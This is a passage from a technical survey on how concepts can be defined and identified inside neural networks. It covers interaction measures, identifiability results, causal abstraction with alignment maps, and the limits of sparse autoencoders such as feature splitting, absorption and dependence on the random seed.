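The most exact proposal, from Quanshi Zhang's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, defines a concept by the effect of a combination of input parts on the output, without referring to any unit or direction. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a network that recognises a dog's face partly from three regions of a picture. If the combination matters, the output score gets an extra contribution when all three regions are visible and loses it when any of them is hidden.

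To measure these contributions, a researcher divides an input into n parts and picks one number to explain, usually the log-odds of the correct class. Hiding a part means replacing it with a fixed baseline value. The researcher records the output v(T) for every possible set T of visible parts, which takes 2ⁿ runs of the network. The interaction of a set of parts S is then

I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T)

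where |S| is the number of parts in S, and the sum covers every subset T of S, including S itself and the empty set. The economist John Harsanyi introduced this quantity in 1963 to analyse bargaining within groups. With two parts, it works out like this:

| Visible parts | Output v | Interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Part 1 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Part 2 | 1 | 1 − 0 = 1 |
| Parts 1 and 2 | 5 | 5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3 |

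Each part alone contributes 1 point, which accounts for 2 of the 5 points. The other 3 appear only when both parts are visible, so they are the effect of the combination.

Adding up the interactions among the visible parts always gives the network's exact output, here 1 + 1 + 3 = 5. Ren and colleagues call this universal matching and treat it as evidence that interactions are faithful to the network, but it holds for any function, even a table of random numbers, because the formula only converts 2ⁿ outputs into 2ⁿ interactions. Sparsity, meaning that only a few of the interactions are large, could show something about networks.

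### How few interactions are enough?

Ren and colleagues tested three language models on sentences in which ten words served as parts, giving 1,024 possible sets. They counted an interaction if it was more than 5 per cent as strong as the strongest one. On average, they found about 29 in OPT-1.3B, 51 in LLaMA-7B and 30 in Aquila-7B.

They also proved an upper limit on the number of strong interactions under three conditions:

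- Interactions among more than some number M of parts have no effect.
- The average output does not fall as more parts become visible.
- The average output does not collapse when parts are hidden. With m′ parts visible, it must be at least (m′/m)^p times the average with m parts visible, where m′ is no larger than m and p is a positive constant.

In the experiments, p was around 0.9 to 1.5, and between 84.5 and 89.9 per cent of sentences met the second condition. The calculated limits averaged 184 to 293 interactions, about six or seven times the actual numbers. The limit isn't useful if positive and negative interactions almost cancel out.

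Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, report sparsity in a wider range of models, including ResNet-50, language models with up to 14 billion weights, and a classifier of three-dimensional shapes. They add OR interactions, which take effect when at least one part of a set is visible. The image and language models each had 2,048 possible effects per input. The average number of strong effects ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across all models and did not depend much on model size. The 100 strongest were enough to predict the outputs for all masked versions of an input with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit.

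Their results also bear on whether interactions survive a change of training data. They trained one VGG16 on each half of Tiny ImageNet, and counted a strong interaction as shared if it was also strong in the second network and had the same sign. More than 70 per cent of the total effect was shared for single parts, but only about 33 per cent for combinations of six parts. Overall, 42.7 per cent of the positive effects and 31.6 per cent of the negative ones were shared. So the complex interactions, which are more like concepts composed of several parts, mostly don't carry over to another network, though the simplest ones mostly do.

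Many interactions also recur from one picture to another. In a network that detected eyeglasses, a dictionary of the 100 most frequent interactions covered 83.0 per cent of the strong interactions in each face. For motorbikes in the shape classifier, the figure was 68.7 per cent. Each input had nine parts, so a dictionary of 100 could include each part alone and every pair, as both AND and OR interactions. Some of this coverage may therefore arise because simple interactions tend to be strong in general.

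### Following interactions through the layers

These interactions describe the whole network and don't show where it computes anything. Two networks that give the same outputs for all masked inputs have the same interactions, however different their layers are. *Layerwise Change of Knowledge in Neural Networks* (Cheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore extended the method to individual layers by training a linear probe on each layer's activations and applying the formula to the probe's output.

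They then compared each layer's interactions with those of the final output. If an interaction has strength 3 in a middle layer and strength 2 in the output, with the same sign, the two share 2 units and the later layers discard 1. If the strengths are 2 and 3, the later layers add 1.

The method found an average of about 21.8 strong interactions per image in the final output for MNIST and 45.6 for CIFAR-10. The early and middle layers of most networks already contained most of these, along with many that the networks did not use in the end. The share of these redundant interactions rose with depth and then fell, so the later layers mainly removed them. In ResNet-20, the later layers dropped complex interactions and added almost nothing new.

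This describes class information in more detail than a probe's error rate does, because it tracks which combinations of parts support a class at each layer. But it has the same weaknesses as probes, so the network may never use an interaction found in a middle layer.

### How much depends on the researcher's choices?

The main objection to interactions is that they depend heavily on the researcher's choices, including the choice of parts. For language models, Zhang and colleagues selected meaningful words and phrases by hand, and for faces they marked nine parts, including the eyes, nose and mouth. For the ImageNet classifiers, they divided an early layer's feature map into 25 blocks and used the ten with the strongest average activity, leaving the other 15 visible throughout. Using all 25 would have required more than 33 million runs per picture. The method can find an interaction between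 the eyes and the nose only if someone has first decided that eyes and noses are parts, so it starts from human concepts and discovers combinations of them.

The baseline matters just as much, because changing it can change the list of interactions for the same network and input. Suppose a network multiplies its two inputs, and both are 2. If hiding an input means setting it to 0, the output is 4 with both inputs visible and 0 otherwise, so the pair has an interaction of 4 and the single inputs have none. If hiding an input means setting it to 1, the output is 1 with neither input visible, 2 with one visible and 4 with both. Each input then has an interaction of 1, and so does the pair.

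Cheng and colleagues use the average value of each image part as its baseline and a special mask token for text, and they acknowledge that such settings can introduce bias. To address this, they point to earlier work that learns the best baseline from the interactions themselves. According to Ren and colleagues, this work uses sparsity to define the best baseline. But if researchers choose a baseline because it makes the interactions sparse, they can't also treat that sparsity as independent evidence.

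Sparsity also depends on which kinds of interaction are allowed. Ren and colleagues discuss a network that recognises the sky if at least one of several patches is blue. With ten patches and a score of 1 for sky, describing this rule takes 1,023 AND interactions, each equal to 1 or −1, but only one OR interaction.

If both AND and OR interactions are allowed, the same outputs can have several explanations. In the two-part example, the AND interactions were 1, 1 and 3. An OR interaction of 1 and an AND interaction of 4 between the two parts would produce the same outputs. Zhang and colleagues choose the explanation with the smallest sum of absolute effects, which generally favours sparse solutions. Here the sum is 5 in both cases, so the rule doesn't determine whether the combination contributes 3 or 4.

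*Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), which uses the same kind of interactions, warns that a little noise in the output can change them considerably, especially those with many parts. The formula for an interaction of k parts adds and subtracts 2ᵏ outputs. If each output has an independent random error, the typical error in an interaction of ten parts is 32 times that of a single output. The group's methods therefore estimate and remove small amounts of noise, which gives the researcher another setting to choose.

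Despite these objections, the sparsity reflects something real about how networks respond to masking, because a method that prefers sparse explanations can't reproduce 1,024 arbitrary outputs from 100 effects. But it may not reveal concepts. A score that adds one point for each visible part would also be sparse, with only ten interactions, all of single parts. Ren and colleagues themselves attribute sparsity to tasks that require smooth performance on partly hidden inputs, not to the network's architecture or the sparsity of its features. They also list tasks without sparse interactions, such as deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones.

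Once the parts, baseline and fitting method are fixed, defining concepts as interactions gives a clear answer in almost every case, and interactions are connected to the output by construction. They pass the retraining test for simple combinations but do much worse for complex ones. It is less clear whether they match human concepts. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (2023) acknowledges that there was no solid guarantee that interactions represent meaningful concepts, and *Explaining Generalization Power of a DNN Using Interactive Concepts* (2023) calls them a simplified definition that no theory ties exactly to human concepts. Zhang and colleagues also accept that a network's inference patterns could be represented in other ways.

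### Does human vagueness excuse a vague definition?

A vague concept can be defined precisely in a network. Many human concepts have no sharp boundary, and people can't say exactly where red becomes orange, for example. Barbiero and colleagues describe such concepts exactly by using a function that gives each object a probability of belonging to a concept, such as 0.9 for "red". They also suggest treating the intensity of red as a continuous quantity, which avoids confusing 90 per cent certainty that something is red with its being a fairly strong red.

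Vagueness is a good reason to accept degrees instead of yes-or-no answers, but not to accept a definition that changes with the examples. Even if "plane" and "shiny tube" both had sharp boundaries, it would still be ambiguous which of the two concepts the network has. The network's activations are exact numbers even for borderline inputs, and the vagueness enters when people match those numbers to a word.

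Concepts may also be hard to define precisely because they depend on one another, as Räz's discussion of colour names suggests. Zaslavsky and colleagues compared how speakers of different languages name the colours on a standard chart. The divisions were gradual, but they closely matched predictions from a theory in which languages balance accuracy against economy. When the number of colour names changes, the boundaries of all the colours can move. Räz suggests that a network's concepts may be linked in the same way because they compete for limited space. He notes, though, that colours exclude one another and form no hierarchy, unlike many other concepts. If he is right, retraining a network on a different list of classes could change its concept of "striped" even if every picture of stripes stayed the same, and a definition of "striped" in isolation would not explain why.

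## Does a network's behaviour fix a single set of concepts?

In the two-part example with outputs of 0, 1, 1 and 5, two different lists of AND and OR interactions gave the same outputs. Concepts defined through units, directions or roles face the same problem. In statistics, something is identifiable if the available evidence determines it uniquely, apart from harmless changes such as renaming or rescaling. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to networks in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, calling an explanation identifiable if no incompatible explanation meets the same standard.

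A network's behaviour can define its concepts precisely only if it fits a single set of them. Suppose a network has two on-off inputs and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is on (the XOR function). It might first compute "at least one is on" and "both are on", and output 1 if the first is true and the second false. Or it might compute "only the first is on" and "only the second is on", and output 1 if either is true. The two methods give the same output for all four possible inputs, so the outputs don't show whether the network has the concept "both". Researchers can also read and change the network's activations, but many sets of concepts often still fit the results.

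### Angles that the outputs do not fix

Replacing the units A and B with their sum and difference left every output unchanged in the earlier example. The same kind of replacement can change the angle between two concepts. Suppose a two-unit layer represents stripes by adding (1, 0) to the activation vector and cats by adding (0, 1), so that the two directions are perpendicular. Now replace every activation vector h with Ah, where

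A = [[1, 1], [0, 1]]

This adds the second unit's output to the first and leaves the second alone:

| Photograph | h | Ah |
|---|---|---|
| Zebra (stripes) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Lion (cat) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Tiger (both) | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |

If a unit in the next layer used the weights u and v, we change them to u and v − u. For the tiger, the unit now computes 2u + (v − u), which is u + v, as before. The other photographs also give the same totals, so all later layers and outputs stay the same. But the direction for cats is now (1, 1). Its angle with the direction for stripes has shrunk from 90 to 45 degrees, and the cosine of that angle has risen from 0 to 1/√2, or 0.71.

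Any other invertible matrix A would also leave the network's behaviour unchanged, if the next weights undid it. A linear probe for stripes works equally well before and after the change, so the change preserves linearly readable information about stripes, but it does not preserve the right angle between stripes and cats.

This matters because researchers often treat perpendicular directions as independent concepts. Suppose someone tries to erase stripes by removing each vector's component along (1, 0). In the original layer, the lion's vector doesn't change. In the rewritten layer, it changes from (1, 1) to (0, 1), and the next unit computes v − u instead of v, as if the lion had a negative amount of stripes.

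A researcher can normally measure the angles in the network itself. But these angles describe only one of infinitely many networks that behave identically, so a researcher who treats them as facts about the network's concepts has to explain why. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a different measure of angle, calculated from the whole set of directions, which doesn't depend on the choice of A. (They are not the group that extracted a sub-network for each class.) However, when there are exactly as many directions as units, every linearly independent set is perpendicular under this measure, so it can't be used to single out one set as the right one.

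### What ReLU rules out

Functions that act on each unit separately, such as ReLU, limit which changes to a real layer can be undone later. Suppose we apply A just before a ReLU. A maps (1, −2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (0, 0) unchanged, and the ReLU then turns both into (0, 0). Without A, the ReLU would have produced (1, 0) and (0, 0). No later layer can undo the change, because it receives the same input in two cases that need different results.

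*On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that the only linear changes a ReLU allows are reordering the units and multiplying each by a positive number. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that the allowed changes for GELU and the sigmoid, two other common activation functions, are also reordering and rescaling.

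The special status of individual units seems to depend on the function that follows them. Godfrey and colleagues changed the weights just before a ReLU in a five-layer CIFAR-10 network, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. Randomly reordering and rescaling the units reduced accuracy much less than randomly rotating them did. Godfrey and colleagues also repeated a test by Bau and colleagues, who had found that mixing the units by rotation sharply reduced the number of matching concepts. In two networks with no unit-by-unit function at the output of each block, rotation did not make the units less interpretable.

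This gives researchers a reason to start with units, but it doesn't make each unit a concept. The toy models of superposition also had a ReLU, and their units still represented several features. Retraining a network also does more than reorder and rescale its units. Godfrey and colleagues joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another that had started from different random weights. When the connecting layer could only reorder and rescale units, the joined networks lost less than about 10 per cent in accuracy at most layers, but they did clearly better with a general linear layer.

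Residual connections complicate the result because all the layers they join must undergo the same change. Godfrey and colleagues found no equivalent rule for layers inside a block. In a transformer, no unit-by-unit function acts directly on the residual stream, where researchers often look for concepts in language models. However, many language models divide the stream's vector by a measure of its length before passing it to each block. Rotations preserve length, but A stretches the lion's vector from length 1 to √2. In models that rescale the stream this way, its individual units have no special status, but the angles between directions may.

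### Factors behind unlabelled data

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) prove in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that looking for statistically independent factors can't identify concepts without further assumptions about both the method and the data. For example, if size and brightness vary independently across a collection of pictures, that independence alone isn't enough for a method to identify them.

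Their theorem concerns two or more independent factors with a continuous distribution. There are always infinitely many ways to turn them into new factors that have exactly the same joint distribution, although every new factor depends on all the old ones. The proof constructs such a change in four steps:

1. Replace each factor with its percentile, which is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.
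2. Convert each percentile to the matching value of a standard normal distribution.
3. Rotate the resulting vector so that each new value mixes all the old ones. A cloud of independent standard normal values is perfectly round, so rotation does not change its distribution.
4. Reverse the first two steps.

Suppose size and brightness are both uniform between 0 and 1, and an object has a size of 0.9 and a brightness of 0.5. On a standard normal scale, these values become 1.28 and 0. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives 0.91 and 0.91, and both convert back to 0.82. If one program draws pictures from size and brightness, a second could draw the same pictures from the new factors by first converting them back to size and brightness. The two programs would produce any given picture equally often, so nobody can tell from unlabelled pictures which factors are the real ones, however many pictures they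 have.

Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven image collections, using six methods meant to give each factor its own number. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how well the models separated the factors. Method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers found no reliable way to pick the good models without labels. Settings chosen on one collection and reused on another did at least as well as a randomly selected model in only 59.3 per cent of trials.

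The theorem covers arbitrary data, and Locatello and colleagues accept that real data may have structure that a method can exploit. The theorem is also about the factors behind a data set, not the workings of a trained classifier. But activation vectors are data too, so independence alone can't identify the concepts in them either.

### Testing an algorithm by changing its steps

Researchers can intervene in a network, which they can't do with a fixed set of pictures. Causal abstraction uses interventions to test whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm with named intermediate steps, matches each step to part of the network, and checks whether changing the part has the same effect as changing the step. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents the theory as a common language for research on the mechanisms inside networks.

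*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses addition as an example. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 involves carrying a one, because 7 + 4 is more than 9, while 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If some part of a network stores the carry, copying that part's activations from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps that give the predicted answer.

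The carry may lie along a direction instead of in particular units, so researchers use an alignment map, a reversible function that converts the activation vector into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the vector back. A method called distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent to make the swaps succeed.

A successful swap ties a concept to the network's behaviour, so it is stronger evidence than a probe. But *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not show where in the network each step of the algorithm takes place. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that several maps can align the same algorithm with the same network.

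### How many explanations fit one small network?

Méloux and colleagues counted the explanations that fit networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network that computes XOR perfectly, with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each and one output. They searched it in two ways.

One search tested each circuit, meaning a sub-network that connects the inputs to the output, with everything else deleted. It found 85 that still computed XOR perfectly. On average, a circuit's activations were consistent with 535.8 different ways of assigning a logical operation, such as AND or OR, to every unit, for a total of 45,543 explanations across the 85 circuits.

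In the other search, they started with just two candidate algorithms for XOR and looked for units that could carry out their steps. Both algorithms fitted the network, and there were 159 ways to match them to its units with perfect interchange intervention accuracy.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. No network had a unique explanation in the first search, and fewer than 2 per cent did in the second. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the counts, but only up to four functions. Large models have far more units than these networks and also perform far more tasks, so it is unclear which effect would be larger.

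The first search probably overstates the problem, because a circuit that works alone may be a spare copy that the full network hardly uses. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a stricter test would have to account for the parts left out. This objection doesn't apply to the 159 matches, which passed interventions on the whole network. Choosing the simplest explanation also left more than one explanation standing.

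Méloux and colleagues also ask whether uniqueness matters. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying quantities but make identical predictions. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept several explanations. But someone who wants to know whether the XOR network has the concept "both" needs the explanations to agree on that.

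### When the map does the work

The results also depend on which alignment maps researchers allow. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the map may be arbitrarily complex, any algorithm for a task can be aligned perfectly with any network that solves the task. The proof's other assumptions are fairly weak. The possible inputs must be countable, and no two may produce the same activation vector in any layer. Every output must be reachable from every layer, and the network must have enough units in a suitable order to match the algorithm's steps.

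The result is less surprising if we think of the map as a look-up table. Each activation vector belongs to only one input, so a complex enough map can infer the input from the vector, compute what the algorithm would do and return an activation vector that leads to the right output. The swap then succeeds whatever the network normally computes.

Sutter and colleagues found that gradient descent can learn such maps. They trained a small network to decide whether two pairs of vectors matched, meaning that the vectors were equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, whether each pair was equal was much harder to find in the third layer than in earlier ones, but with non-linear maps it could be found almost perfectly in all three. The apparent location of the concept therefore depended on the map.

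The language-model experiment used sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the correct next word is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate step, which records the order of the names. Non-linear maps reached 100 per cent accuracy on models with random weights, even though those models can't do the task. This resembles the problem with probes that memorise their answers. The maps failed when the test sentences used names that had not appeared in training, so testing on new kinds of input can expose at least some false alignments.

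Linear maps were nearly perfectly accurate only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues thought this intuitively favoured linear concepts but could not justify the intuition formally. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests that they too had learned part of the task. Sutter and colleagues advise using only linear maps when there is reason to think the concept is stored linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this some support, reporting no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly.

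Sutter and colleagues show in *Parasite Features* that linearity is not enough to fix a single set of concepts. For example, a layer could have two units. The first is −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman", but has no outgoing weights. The second makes the next verb plural if it is positive and singular if it is negative, and it is −0.5 for both words. The activation vectors are therefore (−1, −0.5) and (1, −0.5). If we copy the component along the diagonal (1, 1) from "woman" to "man", the vector for "man" becomes (0, 0.5) and the verb becomes plural. Copying it from "man" to "woman" leaves the verb singular. Both results fit the hypothesis that the network gives women plural verbs, which is false because gender has no effect on the network's output.

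The same thing seems to happen in real models. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1 per cent accuracy. Maps that only rotate its activations did not consistently locate the carry, but a slightly more flexible linear map found two dimensions where swaps worked well. Removing those dimensions left accuracy at 98.8 per cent, compared with about 99.1 per cent after removing random ones. The model therefore hardly seems to need the supposed carry, although other parts may compensate for its loss. The researchers could also use the difference between sums with and without a carry to change answers by amounts other than 10. This suggests that the map created the link to the tens digit.

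### Sparsity and small overlaps

Sparsity can make the directions themselves identifiable. Suppose each picture contains only one of two features, at varying strengths. The activation vectors then lie on two lines through the origin, and explaining each vector with a single direction requires choosing those two lines. If every picture instead contains both features in independent, normally distributed amounts, the vectors may form a round cloud that every pair of perpendicular axes fits equally well. Applying A to the layer moves the two lines but does not change which pictures lie on which line.

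A related condition applies when the directions are already known. Suppose every activation vector is a sum of at most K directions of length one, each multiplied by some coefficient. Let the coherence μ be the largest absolute cosine between any two of them. There is only one such sum for each vector if

μ < 1/(2K − 1)

To see why, suppose two different sums gave the same vector. Subtracting one from the other would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that equals zero. Let c be the size of its largest coefficient. Along the direction with that coefficient, the other terms can cancel at most (2K − 1)μc. If the condition holds, this is less than c, so the combination can't equal zero.

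The limit on coherence is 0.11 for K = 5 and 0.010 for K = 50. The second limit can be impossible to meet, because n directions in d units have a coherence of at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). For 20,000 directions in a layer of 2,048 units, this minimum is 0.021, so the condition can't hold for more than 24 active features. Random directions would typically have a coherence of about 0.13, which allows at most four active features.

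The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a layer that fails it may still have only one decomposition for each vector. Whether a layer meets the condition also depends on the coordinates. In the rewritten layer with stripes and cats, the cosine is 0.71, which is above the limit of 0.33 for two active features, but each vector still has only one decomposition. Hu and colleagues therefore use their own measure of angle when they apply the condition to real models.

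They measure the overlap between directions and the number of active features, and score a set of directions by the highest quantile of both at which the condition holds. The directions come from sparse autoencoders, extra networks that rewrite activation vectors as sums of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The larger of two published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, a language model, scored about 67 to 69 per cent. Their own type of sparse autoencoder scored above 98 per cent on average in all eight combinations of model and data. But the guarantee depends on the pair of directions that overlaps most, and 20,000 directions form about 200 million pairs, so even 2 per cent of them is four million. The condition also fixes only the coefficients for a given dictionary, and sparse autoencoders trained from different random weights can learn different dictionaries.

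### Labels and interventions

Labels can rule out rotated factors. Suppose we know from labels that two pictures show objects of the same size but different brightness. The true factors differ in one number, while the rotated factors differ in both, so the rotated factors can't be right. Locatello and colleagues suggest several sources of such information, including groups of pictures known to share a property, the order of frames in a video, and interaction with the objects.

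This is realistic for concepts that people can vary independently. For example, a linguist can write thousands of sentence pairs that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural. It is much harder for "plane" and "shiny tube", which rarely occur apart, and impossible for a concept nobody has thought of. Intervening on the network removes the need to label every input, but the researcher still has to propose the algorithm and limit which maps between the algorithm and the network are allowed.

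## Can a learned dictionary find the concepts within a layer?

Probes, concept vectors and causal abstraction all require a researcher to name a concept before looking for it. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of directions from a layer's activation vectors alone, so it could in principle find concepts that nobody has thought of.

### Concepts as directions

The method rests on the linear representation hypothesis. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) divide it into two claims: every concept lies along a line with a fixed direction, and an activation vector is a sum of a few such directions, each multiplied by a strength. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) illustrate the addition with an invented example in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*. If the vector for "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3)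 and the vector for "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), the layer represents "dogs jump" as their sum, (2.6, 1.5).

If the hypothesis is true, finding the concepts means working backwards from many such sums to the directions. Under superposition there are more directions than units, so rotating the layer can't separate them. A sparse autoencoder relies instead on the assumption that only a few directions contribute to each vector. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, describe its parts as follows:

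1. The encoder computes f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc) from an activation vector x. The list f has one number for each dictionary entry, and there are usually many times more entries than units. The function σ is a ReLU or a variant of it, and it sets most of the numbers to zero.
2. The decoder computes x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one entry, so x̂ is a weighted sum of the active entries' directions plus a constant.
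3. Training adjusts both parts to minimise |x − x̂|² + λS(f). The first term is the reconstruction error. S(f) is a sparsity penalty, often the sum of the numbers in f, and λ sets how much it counts.

The toy model of superposition with three directions 120 degrees apart is a small example. If the encoder and decoder both use these directions and add no constants, the encoder's output is the toy model's readings after the ReLU. When one feature is active, the decoder reconstructs the activation vector perfectly. When two features are active with strength 1, the reading for each is half what it should be, and the reconstruction is half as long as the activation vector.

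A dictionary can recover the right directions when the hypothesis holds. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activation vectors for a layer of 100 units from 3,200 random directions, with an average of 20 active in each vector. When all the directions were equally common, a TopK sparse autoencoder, which keeps only the k strongest entries for each vector, recovered 99.9 per cent of them.

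### What the dictionaries contain

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a small language model in 2023. Korznikov and colleagues recount that this and other early work found entries for DNA sequences and legal terminology. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues scaled the method up to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. One entry stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and McCoy and colleagues note that strengthening it made the model's responses keep returning to the bridge. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, cite later successes in debugging widely used networks and in finding candidate biomarkers in a model of epigenetic data.

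The dictionaries also account for most of what a layer contributes to the output. The largest one that Leask and colleagues trained on GPT-2 had 98,304 entries for a layer of 768 units, and an average of 44 were active at a time. Setting the layer's activations to zero raises the model's prediction error, and replacing them with the dictionary's reconstructions avoids 98 per cent of that rise. The rise is large, so the remaining 2 per cent may still matter, but the few dozen active entries carry most of the information.

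An entry like the one for the bridge has a plain human label and a predictable effect on the output. Most single units don't have both. This makes dictionaries useful, but it doesn't establish that their entries are the network's own concepts, since a different dictionary might be just as useful.

### What happens when the dictionary grows

The concepts a dictionary finds depend on its number of entries, which someone has to choose. Bricken and colleagues found an entry for base64, a way of writing data as text. In a larger dictionary, it split into separate entries for letters, digits and encoded plain text, which is called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a similar split in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, with one entry for words that start with a capital L and another for words that start with a small l.

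Splitting alone might be harmless, like a map that shows more detail at a larger scale. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger dictionaries do anything else. They looked for what they call canonical units, which would be unique, complete and indivisible.

To test whether the dictionaries were complete, they added entries from larger GPT-2 dictionaries to smaller ones and measured the reconstruction error. Of the 1,536 entries in one dictionary, 657 had no close match (a cosine of at least 0.7) among the 768 entries of the next smaller one. Adding entries without a match generally reduced the error, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. For example, the larger dictionary had an entry for the phrase "make sure". Where that entry was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than elsewhere, compared with 0.29 higher for the larger dictionary.

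A second sparse autoencoder was trained on the directions of the first to test whether entries could be broken down. It described the 49,152 directions with 2,304 entries, using about four for each direction. The direction for "Albert Einstein" broke down into entries for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only the labels of an entry's parts, a language model picked the correct entry from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for guessing.

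The sparsity penalty explains why large dictionaries contain such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six entries, one for each colour and each shape, uses two of them to describe a blue square, while a dictionary with nine entries, one for each combination, uses only one. The second description is sparser, although "blue" and "square" are the better candidates for basic concepts.

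The second autoencoder explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, so "Einstein" may be partly a concept in its own right. But the results are strong evidence against the idea that a large enough dictionary would give a final list of concepts. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing a dictionary size that suits the task.

### An entry that misses "short"

A dictionary entry can also have exceptions that its label doesn't show. Chanin and colleagues looked for entries that detect a word's first letter, a property that anyone can check. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, one entry seemed to stand for "starts with S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A linear probe on the same layer detected the S in "short", and the model could spell the word.

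The information was in another entry, which responded to various spellings of "short". Its direction had a cosine of 0.12 with the probe's direction for S, about a fifth of the main entry's, but it was about five times as active on that word. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for the right letter, but had no significant effect when Chanin and colleagues first removed the part of its direction that pointed towards S. They call this feature absorption, because the specific entry has absorbed the general one.

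Absorption follows from the sparsity penalty. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" have perpendicular directions s and t of length one, and the word "short" produces s + t. A dictionary with a separate entry for each direction needs both at strength 1, for a penalty of 2. If the entry for "short" instead has the direction (s + t)/√2, that entry alone can reconstruct the vector at strength √2, for a penalty of about 1.41. The reconstruction is still exact because the word "short" always starts with S. The dictionary therefore gets a lower penalty by using the general "starts with S" entry for every S-word except "short".

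Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy model with four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the sparse autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only together with another, absorption appeared, but the two independent features were unaffected. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds trained by others, and it was more common in larger and sparser ones. They probably undercounted, because they included only cases where one absorbing entry clearly dominates. Their method also can't cover the last layers, where the model has already moved the spelling information to another position in the text. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, avoids this layer restriction by measuring how far the active entries point in the probe's direction.

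So an entry is definitely either active or inactive on every input, but "starts with S" is the wrong name for what it detects. This is a serious problem for using an entry to detect, say, deception, because the examples where the entry is active don't include the cases it misses.

One way to address absorption is to build the hierarchy into the dictionary. Nested, or Matryoshka, dictionaries are trained at several sizes at once, with each smaller dictionary contained in the next. The small ones have to reconstruct the activations without the specific entries, so training discourages general entries that fail to activate where a specific entry applies. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns an explicit hierarchy of entries, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with small subspaces. Both papers use the first-letter task to measure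 absorption.

A nested dictionary can still miss most of the true features. Korznikov and colleagues repeated their artificial test with some features much more common than others, as in real text. The nested dictionary and two other types recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. TopK did best, with 43 per cent. All four explained about 71 per cent of the variance, so reconstruction quality was a poor guide to whether the entries were right. The test is hard because 20 features are active in 100 units, far more than the coherence condition guarantees can be separated. It also contains no hierarchies, which nested dictionaries are designed to handle.

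### Do two runs find the same entries?

A dictionary of the network's own concepts should not depend on the random seed used to train it. In an encouraging early result, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two random seeds.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used larger dictionaries and the TopK method. They trained two sparse autoencoders on the same data in the same order, changing only the starting weights. They then paired each entry in one dictionary with an entry in the other so that the paired directions were as similar as possible overall. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both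 cases.

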